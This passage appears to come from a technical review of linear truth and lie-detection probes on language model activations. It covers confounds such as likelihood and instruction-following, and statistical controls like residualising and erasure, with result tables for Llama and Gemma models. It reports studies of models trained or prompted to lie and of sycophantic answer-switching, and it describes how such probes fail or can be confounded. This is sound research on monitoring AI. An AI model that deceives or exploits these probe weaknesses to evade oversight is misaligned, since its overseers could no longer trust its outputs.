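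A control uses the same replies under the assistant prompt, so the changes in score must come from the context, not the tone of the replies. One probe, which uses the follow-up question "Did you lie?", had an AUROC of 0.991 under the assistant prompt and 0.328 under the persona prompts.

Two smaller sets test other explanations. In the persona-belief set, the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the model's answer need not agree with her. In the compliance set, some prompts require an answer in square brackets. The true reply to "What is 7+6?" is then "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false reply is "[11]", which follows it. Other prompts require parentheses, so the type of bracket doesn't identify the true reply.

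### Results for Llama 3.3 70B

Two of the probes in the comparison were trained on true and false statements, both affirmative and negated. One used plain text, and the other used statements presented as chat replies. Two more probes were trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Their training data contained no false statements, so their labels were based on the instruction rather than the truth of the text. A fifth was trained on stories in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

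The follow-up probe, from Cooney, Africa and Irving's *Did you lie?* (2026), reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to the follow-up question. Changing the question to ask whether the reply was honest or truthful lowered the median balanced accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.79. Of the last three probes in the table, one was trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt, and each of the other two comes from a single question answered both "yes" and "no".

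| Training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Shared persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| Statements, chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Honesty instructions, unsupervised | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.824 |
| Honesty instructions, logistic regression | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| Role-play stories | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
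| "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.325 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 0.655 |

The probes trained on statements did very well on the likelihood set, so they aren't detecting how probable the reply is in context. The probes trained on honesty instructions and role-play stories scored only 0.399 to 0.720.

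Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many existing probes strongly track concepts such as likelihood or compliance. That seems too strong for likelihood, because a probe that mostly tracked likelihood would score near 0, and the lowest score is 0.399. Scores in the middle of the range could mean that the probe responds to both truth and likelihood, which favor opposite answers here, or that it works badly on a number game.

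Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) give a reason to take the second possibility seriously in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They measured how much a premise changes a probe's score for the claim that follows it, then replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters. For probes trained without premises on Llama-2-7B, the irrelevant text often changed the score about as much as the real premise did. A useful control for the number game would be to run the same rounds with correct replies and award points for correct answers. If a probe also scored 0.6 in those rounds, likelihood would not be the explanation.

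The evidence about compliance is much stronger. Eight of the nine earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.032 and 0.393, so they usually ranked the false reply in the correct brackets above the true reply in the wrong ones. The ninth scored 0.956, but its developers had reversed its direction because it worked better that way, and without the reversal it would score 0.044.

### Results for the Gemma models

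Von Klinski and colleagues repeated the tests with two models from Google, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

| Training data | Likelihood, Gemma 3 | Likelihood, Gemma 4 | Compliance, Gemma 3 | Compliance, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, plain text | 0.956 | 0.592 | 0.050 | 0.514 |
| Statements, chat format | 0.836 | 0.999 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Honesty instructions, unsupervised | 0.870 | 0.302 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
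| Honesty instructions, logistic regression | 0.370 | 0.526 | 0.074 | 0.285 |
| Role-play stories | 0.471 | 0.788 | 0.113 | 0.795 |
| "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
| Replies to the same prompt | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.355 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.558 | 0.257 | 0.492 | 0.970 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.573 | 0.476 | 0.082 | 0.551 |

The compliance problem is less general than the Llama results suggest. Seven of the nine probes fall below chance on Gemma 3, but only four do on Gemma 4. The same training data can also produce very different probes in different models. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt has a compliance score of 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4.

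Part of this instability probably comes from the test sets, whose items are nearly identical in form. If truth has slightly more weight than the competing feature, the probe gets almost every pair right, and if it has slightly less, the probe gets almost every pair wrong. On the persona-belief set, the chat-format statement probe scored 0.791, 0.000 and 1.000 on the three models. A score near 0 or 1 on such a set shows which feature has more weight, but not how much more.

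On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.990, but it scored only 0.171 under the shared persona prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues take this to mean that other confounds remain to be found.

### Likelihood or obedience

Prompts that make a false answer likely usually do so by making it the response the model is supposed to give. In the number game, the likely false answer also earns a point, and under a persona prompt it also follows the instructions. A probe could therefore score low on either set because the false answer is likely or because the model is following the prompt.

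The compliance set helps only if it reverses obedience without reversing likelihood, and von Klinski and colleagues report no likelihoods for it. As an invented example, suppose the model gives the required square bracket a probability of 0.999 and the forbidden parenthesis 0.0005, and after either one gives 13 a probability of 0.99 and 11 a probability of 0.001. The true reply "(13)" then has a total probability of about 0.0005, and the false reply "[11]" about 0.001. The false reply is only twice as probable, and slightly different numbers would make the true reply more probable. If only the number's probability is counted, the true reply is far more probable.

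The two columns clearly measure different things, though. Both statement probes are almost perfect on likelihood and inverted on compliance. Extending the earlier probe score, let $C$ be $+1$ if a reply does what the prompt calls for and $-1$ if it doesn't, so that the score is $ay + bL + cC$. In the number game, $L = C = -y$, so the gap between the true and the false reply is

$$2(a - b - c).$$

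In the compliance set, $C = -y$ and $L = \ell y$, where $\ell$ is unknown but lies between $-1$ and $1$. The gap there is

$$2(a + b\ell - c).$$

If $b$ is not negative, the second gap is at least as large as the first, so a probe that passes the number game should also pass the compliance test. The statement probes don't fit this pattern. Either the activations represent earning a point differently from obeying a formatting rule, or the truth signal is stronger in the game, where the prompt supplies the answer.

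The plain-text statement probe was trained on statements without any instructions, so compliance never varied and the probe can't have learned it as a shortcut to the label. It must have learned some feature that false statements share with replies that break a rule. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training chat models to be honest ties dishonesty to disobedience in their activations. A general signal for "this is a mistake" would have the same effect.

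Separating likelihood from obedience takes contexts in which the requested answer and the likely answer differ:

| | True answer is likely | False answer is likely |
|---|---|---|
| **No request for a false answer** | Ordinary questions | Models trained to lie |
| **Request for a false answer** | Models that ignore the request | Number game, shared persona prompts |

Models differ greatly in how far they follow instructions to answer falsely. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told several models to be deceptive and judge statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 10%, while Mistral-7B's fell only from 96% to 92%. Mistral's activations would therefore suit a test in which the model is told to give the false answer but is still likely to give the true one. Long and colleagues,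 however, probed only Llama and Gemma.

*Did you lie?* covers the opposite case, using 13 models trained to lie without an instruction in the prompt. Their written reasoning gives evidence that they believe the opposite of what they say. The paper reports that every detector based on activations or log-probabilities did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. Obedience to the prompt can't explain that drop. Likelihood might, but training also changes the activations, so a probe could fail for that reason alone.

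### Probes trained where truth and the prescribed answer agree

A probe's training data can leave it open to this problem, as Jayabahu's game with a secret bit shows. The prescribed answer in the game is the truth for an ally and the opposite for an opponent, and Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every opponent trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials ranked the true bit with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

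The second probe had about 700 training examples and the first about 350, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

Jayabahu also separates the answer from the symbol that expresses it. The probe reads the activation from which the model computes its next token, so if the model always writes "1" for a bit of 1, the probe could be detecting the digit the model is about to write. In the main experiments, each prompt therefore defines a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with a letter. The letter gives no information about the bit without the code. Jayabahu recommends this design for probe evaluations generally, along with a check that the symbol and the answer are unrelated in the data.

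The same precaution would help with yes-or-no questions. If "Yes" is the true answer more often than "No", or if the prompt makes one of them the likely token, a probe near the output can score well by detecting the word.

Two of the reward-trained models told allies the truth but gave opponents the same answer every time, regardless of the bit. The prescribed answer to opponents was still the opposite of the truth, so an ally-trained probe that followed the prescribed answer should have inverted. Instead, the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969, which suggests that inversion depends on what the model is about to say and not only on what the task calls for. But these models had never learned to give opponents the prescribed answer, so their activations may not have represented it.

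As in the number game, the prompt contains the truth, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, the bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying, although this model was told to deceive opponents rather than trained to do so through rewards.

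Long and colleagues' probing results have a similar ambiguity. They trained separate probes under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, and could predict the instructed answer in all three cases. They infer from this that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. But under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with its sign reversed. Its accuracy therefore can't show which one the activations represent. Applying one fixed probe under all three instructions, as Jayabahu recommends, would be more informative.

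### Training on forced wrong answers

Von Klinski and colleagues' own remedy also adds training examples in which the prescribed answer is false. They start with affirmative and negated statements in chat format, then add yes-or-no questions, each with an instruction that prescribes the false answer, such as "No matter the question, always answer with No". They include both answers in the training data and label each by whether it is factually correct. For "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?", they label "Yes" as true even though the instruction is to answer "No". All three models assigned the false answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

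A simplified version of the three formats shows why this should work:

| Training format | Truth | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements | $y$ | $y$ | $y$ |
| Negated statements | $y$ | $-y$ | $y$ |
| Forced wrong answers | $y$ | $-y$ | $-y$ |

A probe that used only likelihood and compliance, with weights $b$ and $c$, would give the first format the score $(b+c)y$ and the third $-(b+c)y$, so no choice of weights classifies both correctly. The statement probes lacked the third format, and a pure compliance probe ($b=0$, $c=1$) fits the first two perfectly.

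The resulting probe scored 1.000 on all three confound tests with Llama and at least 0.988 on each with the Gemma models. Under shared persona prompts, it scored 0.976 for Llama, 0.900 for Gemma 3 and 0.988 for Gemma 4.

The perfect scores are weak evidence that the probe detects truth in general, because in both the number game and the bracket rule the false answer is the likely and requested one, as it is in the new training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues themselves say that these results should not come as a big surprise. The persona results are more informative, because a prompt that describes a medieval physician is very different from an order to answer "No". But the persona prompts still make the false answer the likely and requested one, as in training.

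Von Klinski and colleagues also built the probe up one change at a time, which shows what each part contributes on Llama:

| Version | Compliance | Shared persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text statements, last token of the statement | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| The same, read at the end-of-turn token | 0.164 | 0.898 |
| Chat format added | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Forced wrong answers added | 1.000 | 0.975 |

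The forced wrong answers account for the whole improvement on the compliance test. Under the persona prompts, most of the gain came from reading the activation at the token that marks the end of the reply. The original statement probe therefore did poorly under these prompts mostly because of where it read the activation, and its poor result is little evidence about likelihood or obedience.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) had tried a similar remedy some months earlier in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, but it failed. They trained a probe on yes-or-no science questions in Gemma 3 27B, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 12%, and the probe began to rank false answers above true ones. They then added opposite-day versions of the questions to the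 probe's training data, still with factual labels, so that the probe worked in both contexts.

They next placed a long scripted conversation before the questions, such as one in which the model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras. The new probe still worked on general science questions but inverted on questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%. The effect was much weaker when the earlier text was a clearly labelled science-fiction story.

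A probe that works under one kind of reversal can therefore fail under another, even when both make the false answer likely. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and name longer conversations as a next step. The chakra conversation would be a good test of their probe, because the probe's training data contain nothing like it.

### Which answer counts as true

Adding reversed contexts to the training data helps only if the labels follow the facts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) instead labelled statements by whether they matched what the user expects. They put statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and labelled the true ones as lies.

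With these labels, a probe that tracks literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracks the expected answer should score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts in Llama 3.3 70B scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on the reversed set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. Ying and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise, but the labels explain at least the direction of the result. The probe had learned from the reversed set to score false statements higher, and it tended to do the same with ordinary facts.

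Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all their datasets together. It did well on every one, and they conclude that a general truth direction exists. To do well on the reversed set, however, the probe has to rank false statements above true ones, so it must track the expected answer rather than the literal truth. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on the same model with similar contexts, and it learned the opposite rule and also did well. Llama's activations evidently contain enough information for either probe, and the labels in the reversed contexts determine which one training produces.

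Another of Ying and colleagues' datasets contains no instructions to lie. They asked the model science and maths questions to find its default answers, then asked again with a short biography of an expert who prefers a particular option. A case is deceptive if the expert prefers a different answer and the model switches to it, and honest if the expert prefers the model's original answer and the model keeps it. The model produces both replies and both agree with the expert, so they should differ little in likelihood or obedience.

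Probes trained on ordinary truths separated these cases poorly, with an AUROC of 0.62 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.74 for its base version. Likelihood probably doesn't explain this, but the model may have accepted the expert's answer as true. It switched answers more often when it was initially less confident, as one would expect if it sometimes did accept the expert's answer.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) checks the default answer more strictly, keeping a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the same answer in all ten trial runs. It then adds a hint that pushes the model towards a different answer. It drops replies that mention the answer key, so that the text doesn't reveal which cases are deceptive. If a probe failed on these questions, uncertainty about the original answer would be a less likely reason.

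## Removing log-probability from probe scores statistically

The designs described so far need specially chosen statements or prompts. Researchers can also use an ordinary set of true and false statements and remove the effect of likelihood statistically. For each statement they need the truth label $y$, the probe's score $s$ and the log-probability $\ell$ under the probed model. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes $\ell$ when it processes the statement. But the result is hard to interpret, because a probe that detects only likelihood can pass the test and a probe that detects only truth can come close to failing it.

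### Four procedures

To residualise a score, a researcher regresses it on log-probability and computes the AUROC of the remainder:

$$e = s - (\hat{\alpha} + \hat{\beta}\,\ell), \qquad \hat{\beta} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, \ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

The regression should use only training statements. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies this method to a different nuisance variable, prompt length. Its probe predicts whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will be correct. The paper fits a regression on the training tasks to predict each of the activation's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then subtracts the predictions. A probe trained on prompt length alone serves as the baseline.

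Partial correlation adjusts the truth label as well as the score, then correlates the two remainders. It needs only the three pairwise correlations:

$$r_{sy\cdot\ell} = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{s\ell}\,r_{y\ell}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{s\ell}^2)(1 - r_{y\ell}^2)}}$$

A nested comparison treats truth as the outcome. The researcher fits one model with log-probability alone and another with the probe's score added:

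$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ell \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = a' + b'\,\ell + c'\,s$$

If the larger model predicts the truth of held-out statements better, the score contains information that log-probability lacks.

Erasure changes the activations instead of the scores. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for removing everything that a linear model could use to predict a chosen variable, and *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) sets out the version for continuous variables such as log-probability. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the covariance of the activation with $\ell$, and let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ be the mean and covariance of the activations. For a single variable the formula becomes

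$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c}\,\frac{\mathbf{c}^T\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{c}^T\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{c}}.$$

The numerator is proportional to the best linear prediction of $\ell$ from the activation. The researcher then trains a new truth probe on $\mathbf{x}'$.

*LEACE* also has a simpler formula for cases where the variable is available for every test item, as log-probability is:

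$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c}\,\frac{\ell - \bar{\ell}}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

Applying an existing linear probe with weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ to these activations gives the score $s - \hat{\beta}(\ell - \bar{\ell})$, which is the residualised score plus a constant. Erasure therefore produces different results from residualising only if the researcher uses the first formula or retrains the probe.

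Erasure removes only linear information about a variable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the erased variable, and that even a linear score can still partly rank items by it.

### A worked example

In Marks and Tegmark's affirmative city statements, the correlation between truth and log-probability is .85. Suppose that a probe's score has a correlation of .90 with truth and .80 with log-probability. (These two values are invented.) The partial correlation is

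$$\frac{.90 - .80 \times .85}{\sqrt{(1 - .80^2)(1 - .85^2)}} = \frac{.22}{.316} \approx .70.$$

If the probe were related to truth only through likelihood, its correlation with truth would be $.80 \times .85 = .68$ and the partial correlation would be zero. So .70 looks like strong evidence that the probe detects something beyond likelihood.

Residualising gives a lower figure for the same probe. The residual's correlation with truth is only $.22/.60 = .37$. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in two classes of equal size, the AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.71.

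Much of this fall would occur with any probe. Even a perfect truth probe, with $s = y$, would drop to an AUROC of 0.81, because the regression on log-probability also removes the part of the truth signal that correlates with log-probability. If truth and log-probability had a correlation of .95, the perfect probe would drop to 0.68, although its partial correlation with truth would still be 1. Researchers who want an adjusted AUROC can avoid this loss by including truth in the regression and subtracting only the log-probability term. The slope of that term then depends on how scores vary with log-probability among true statements and among false ones, so it is zero for the perfect probe.

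Erasure causes the same loss. In the earlier model with a truth direction $\mathbf{u}$ and a likelihood direction $\mathbf{v}$, let $\mathbf{x} = y\,\mathbf{u} + \ell\,\mathbf{v}$, where $y$ and $\ell$ have unit variance and a correlation of $r$. The simpler formula then gives

$$\mathbf{x}' = (y - r\,\ell)\,\mathbf{u}.$$

Erasing the likelihood direction also removes a share $r^2$ of the variance along the truth direction, which is 72% at $r = .85$ and 90% at $r = .95$. A variant called SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also evaluates, removes the unwanted variable while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. Here it would keep the truth signal, but only if truth and likelihood covary with the activations along different directions. If the two directions were the same, no linear map could remove one and keep the other.

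### Four ways the adjustment can fail

A strong correlation $r$ between truth and log-probability makes the estimated truth coefficient imprecise. Its variance grows by a factor of $1/(1 - r^2)$, which is 3.6 at $r = .85$ and 10.3 at $r = .95$. To match the precision of 200 statements with no correlation, a researcher would need about 720 statements at .85 and about 2,050 at .95.

Few of those statements would be informative. If log-probability is normally distributed within each class and has a correlation of .95 with truth, only about 1 statement in 850 is on the wrong side of the midpoint between the classes. With so few exceptions, the regression mostly extrapolates, which relies on the relation between score and log-probability within each class continuing across the gap between them.

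Measurement error in the control variable is a less obvious problem. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied social science claims that one measure predicts an outcome even after controlling for another. When the control variable is measured imperfectly, the regression removes only part of its influence, and the rest appears as an effect of the other measure. They found false-positive rates close to 100% in some conditions. Rates were highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures, because more data makes the leftover influence easier to detect.

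Because a model returns the same log-probability for a statement every time, the error here comes not from random noise but from a mismatch between the likelihood that the researcher measures and the likelihood that the probe detects. Perplexity, for example, dilutes the effect of the word that makes a statement true or false. Suppose that a probe detects only the association between a city and a country, that its score correlates .90 with this association, and that the association correlates .85 with truth. If 80% of the variance in the researcher's measure comes from association and the rest is unrelated, the partial correlation between score and truth, controlling for that measure, is .40. With 100 statements, that is highly significant ($t \approx 4.3$), even though the probe has no information about truth beyond association.

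The same calculation shows that the worked example is fragile. If only 76% of the variance in log-probability came from whatever the probe detects, that would explain the whole partial correlation of .70. The detected feature would then need a correlation of .98 with truth, which is plausible for affirmative city statements because the association between city and country coincides with truth almost completely.

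Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate an unobserved quantity from several imperfect measures of it. For probes, the measures could be perplexity, the log-probability of the deciding word and a rating of association. The approach helps only if the measures together capture the form of likelihood that the probe detects.

A curved relationship between probe score and log-probability causes false positives even when log-probability is measured perfectly. For example, a probe that outputs +1 if a statement's log-probability is above the midpoint and −1 otherwise depends only on log-probability. With the city correlation of .85 and normal classes, its partial correlation with truth is still .59, because a linear regression on log-probability can't fit the step exactly. Real probes can behave like this after a logistic function squashes their scores towards 0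 and 1, so researchers should use the score before that function. They can also add curved terms to the regression, or compare true and false statements only within narrow bands of log-probability. A nested comparison would handle this case correctly, because the log-odds of truth are a linear function of log-probability when the classes are normal with equal spread.

The adjustment can also remove a real truth signal. Learning a fact may make the true word more probable and also give the model's activations the information that a truth probe reads. Suppose a model forms an internal estimate of truth that correlates at .90 with actual truth. The probe reads only this estimate, and its score correlates with the estimate at .90. The estimate also drives log-probability, and the two correlate at .95. The probe's score then correlates at .81 with truth, but the partial correlation controlling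 for log-probability is only .29.

| What the probe detects | Score and truth | Score and log-probability | Truth and log-probability | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (worked example) | .90 | .80 | .85 | .70 |
| Log-probability, as a step | .89 | .87 | .85 | .59 |
| Association, imperfectly measured | .77 | .80 | .76 | .40 |
| The model's estimate of truth | .81 | .86 | .86 | .29 |

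The only probe in the table that is known to detect truth has the lowest partial correlation. More data wouldn't change this, because the table gives population values. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* illustrates the general problem with diet. Sodium intake is a confounder if it affects both energy intake and blood pressure, but a mediator if energy intake affects blood pressure through it. The correlations and the statistical test are identical in both cases. Whether researchers should adjust for likelihood therefore depends on how the model computes it, which they can't determine from these three variables.

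### Statements that need less adjustment

A likelihood-matched set avoids two of these problems. The variance isn't inflated if truth and log-probability are uncorrelated, and no function of log-probability can separate true from false statements if its distribution is the same for both. Measurement remains a problem, because matching on perplexity doesn't remove differences in other kinds of likelihood that perplexity misses. Tight matching also tends to keep facts that the model never learned.

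An anti-correlated set is more robust because a probe whose score rises with likelihood will have an AUROC below 0.5 on it, whatever the shape of the relationship. Imperfect measurement can't make such a probe look like a truth probe, since any leftover influence of likelihood lowers the AUROC. Researchers also subtract nothing, so they keep the truth signal that log-probability shares. This protection covers only features whose correlation with truth reverses along with that of likelihood. In the number game, for example, a probe could still succeed by comparing the reply with the correct answer in the prompt.

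Regression works best on a mixture of statements whose truth correlates positively with log-probability and statements whose truth correlates negatively with it. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, the correlation is .85 for affirmative statements and −.63 for negated ones. If a researcher combined equal numbers of each and standardised log-probability within each polarity, the overall correlation would be $(.85 - .63)/2 = .11$. The variance of the estimated truth coefficient would then be only about 1% larger than with no correlation.

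Using changes in probe score is another way to avoid the regression. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether models trained to play historical figures defend a statement more firmly when the truth probe scores it higher. Plausible statements might both score higher and be easier to defend, so the researchers repeated the analysis using how much training changed each statement's score. Subtracting the score from before training cancels any plausibility the statement had from the start. However, training can also make the statement more probable, and the subtraction doesn't remove that change.

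### Adjusted and nested comparisons in practice

No published study seems to have regressed log-probability out of a truth probe's scores on standalone true and false statements, or to have erased a log-probability direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that removing a learned correctness direction lowered the AUROC of correctness probes from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.5 in five models, which shows that the probes needed that direction. Removing a log-probability direction and retraining the probes would show how far they depend on likelihood.

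The closest study, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applies residualising to models' answers to questions. Lu took one right and one wrong answer to each question from four models and asked each model whether its own answers were correct. The informative cases are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu fitted one direction for correctness and another for self-judgement on maths problems, tested both on questions about film casts, and then repeated this with the two datasets swapped.

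On the conflicting cases, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441. Lu then residualised both directions' scores on the answer's average log-probability and length. The gap between the two AUROCs ranged from 0.138 to 0.761 before this adjustment and from 0.180 to 0.751 after it.

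Likelihood still mattered in one model, OLMo-3-7B. On maths, log-probability alone predicted the model's self-judgement with an AUROC of 0.768, and adjusting for it reduced the gap from 0.334 to 0.180. When Lu fitted directions on film questions and tested them on TruthfulQA, the adjustment reduced the gap from 0.193 to −0.030.

Lu's results also show that, even after a successful adjustment for likelihood, a probe could still track the model's endorsement of an answer more closely than its correctness. Even a mass-mean probe fitted only on correctness labels usually ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This is a problem for detecting errors, but it may be less of one for detecting lies, where the goal is to recover the model's own view of the answer.

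Nested comparisons are more common, but they usually involve predicting whether a model's answer is wrong. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the models had to name the catalogue identifiers of attack techniques or software weaknesses, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other used multiple-choice questions.

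Their baseline combined five kinds of information: the chosen answer, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals that included token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They trained one classifier on each kind and another to combine the results, then added the output of a classifier trained on activations. The last column below shows the gain in AUROC as the share of wrongly ranked pairs that it corrects.

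| Model and task | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain | Errors in ranking removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues emphasise that activations can perform well alone but add little to the baseline, as on the identifier task. The small gain there is partly a ceiling effect, since the baseline left almost no room for improvement. As a share of the baseline's remaining errors, the gains are similar across the tasks, especially since Llama's multiple-choice gain fell to 0.0387 (17% of the errors) when the baseline included the model's full response.

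One variant comes close to the missing study. Li and colleagues turned each identifier into a standalone statement that it exists in the catalogue and trained the probe on those statements. The AUROC for activations alone rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain over the baseline was still only 0.0043. This small gain doesn't mean that the probe was detecting likelihood, because the baseline could have learned which identifiers exist from the labelled examples. A classifier given only the identifiers in the answer reached 0.9826.

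Such results depend strongly on the baseline. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and the other signals in that group, the gain from activations rose but overall performance fell. On Kirin's logic puzzles, adding activations to a baseline of only log-probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153, from 0.530 to 0.683. When the baseline also included features of the question, the gain was 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

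*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that activations improved the prediction of correct answers by at most 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, propose subtracting the performance a detector could achieve using only the question. They point out that a model may be right about nearly every question in one subject and wrong about nearly every question in another, so a detector can succeed by recognising the subject. This shortcut matters less in datasets where every subject appears in both a true and a false statement.

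Liu and colleagues tested the reverse, whether output probabilities improve a probe's predictions. They averaged the two predictions, using a weight chosen on 500 validation examples, and beat the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on science questions, accuracy was 84.1% from output probabilities, 88.6% from the probe and 90.5% from both. The probabilities evidently contained useful information that the probe's predictions did not.

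Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared detectors side by side in *PARALLAX*, but such a comparison can't show how much the detectors' information overlaps. On HaluBench, the linear probe and the classifier trained on log-probability statistics could have succeeded on largely the same cases. On two other datasets, the log-probability classifier far outperformed the probe, scoring 0.87 against the probe's 0.54 on HaluEval and 0.57 on MedHallu.

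Those two results probably reflect how the datasets were built. The HaluEval prompts contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer, and a word-overlap measure that used no language model reached 0.98. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested another of their activation probes on answers the model wrote freely, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They flag any detector that scores within 0.05 of the word-overlap measure. On HaluBench, the probe leads that measure by 0.14 in the main results, but elsewhere they report the measure's AUROC on freely written answers as about 0.50, which would make the lead much larger.

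### Grammaticality as a precedent

Linguists have a similar problem separating grammaticality from likelihood. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, so it may be more probable than a correct sentence with an unusual meaning. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes on 50,000 ordinary sentences and copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probes read the activation at the last token, usually a punctuation mark, in six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

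On three English benchmarks, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than log-probability per token did. The rank correlation between probe score and log-probability ranged from .09 to .47. Adding log-probability to the probe as an extra input did not consistently improve results.

Likelihood may still play a part in the probe despite that last result. Wang and colleagues also used a linear regression to predict log-probability from the activations, and it explained 51–73% of the variance. A probe with access to the whole activation may therefore have most of the useful information about likelihood. To test whether the probe captures more than likelihood, a researcher has to start from log-probability and add the probe's score.

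The better evidence comes from pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in whether they make sense. Log-probability should do better than the probe on these pairs, and it did. If the probe merely measured likelihood well, it should have done well on both kinds of test.

The moderate correlations can't hold on ordinary truth datasets. If truth correlates at .85 with log-probability and .90 with a probe's score, the score and log-probability must correlate at .54 or higher, whatever the probe detects. If truth correlates at .95 with log-probability, as in the Spanish translations, that minimum rises to .72. A high correlation between score and log-probability on such data is therefore no evidence against a truth probe. A better equivalent of the plausibility test would use pairs of true statements that differ widely in likelihood, such as a familiar fact and a surprising one. A truth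 probe should give both statements in a pair similar scores.
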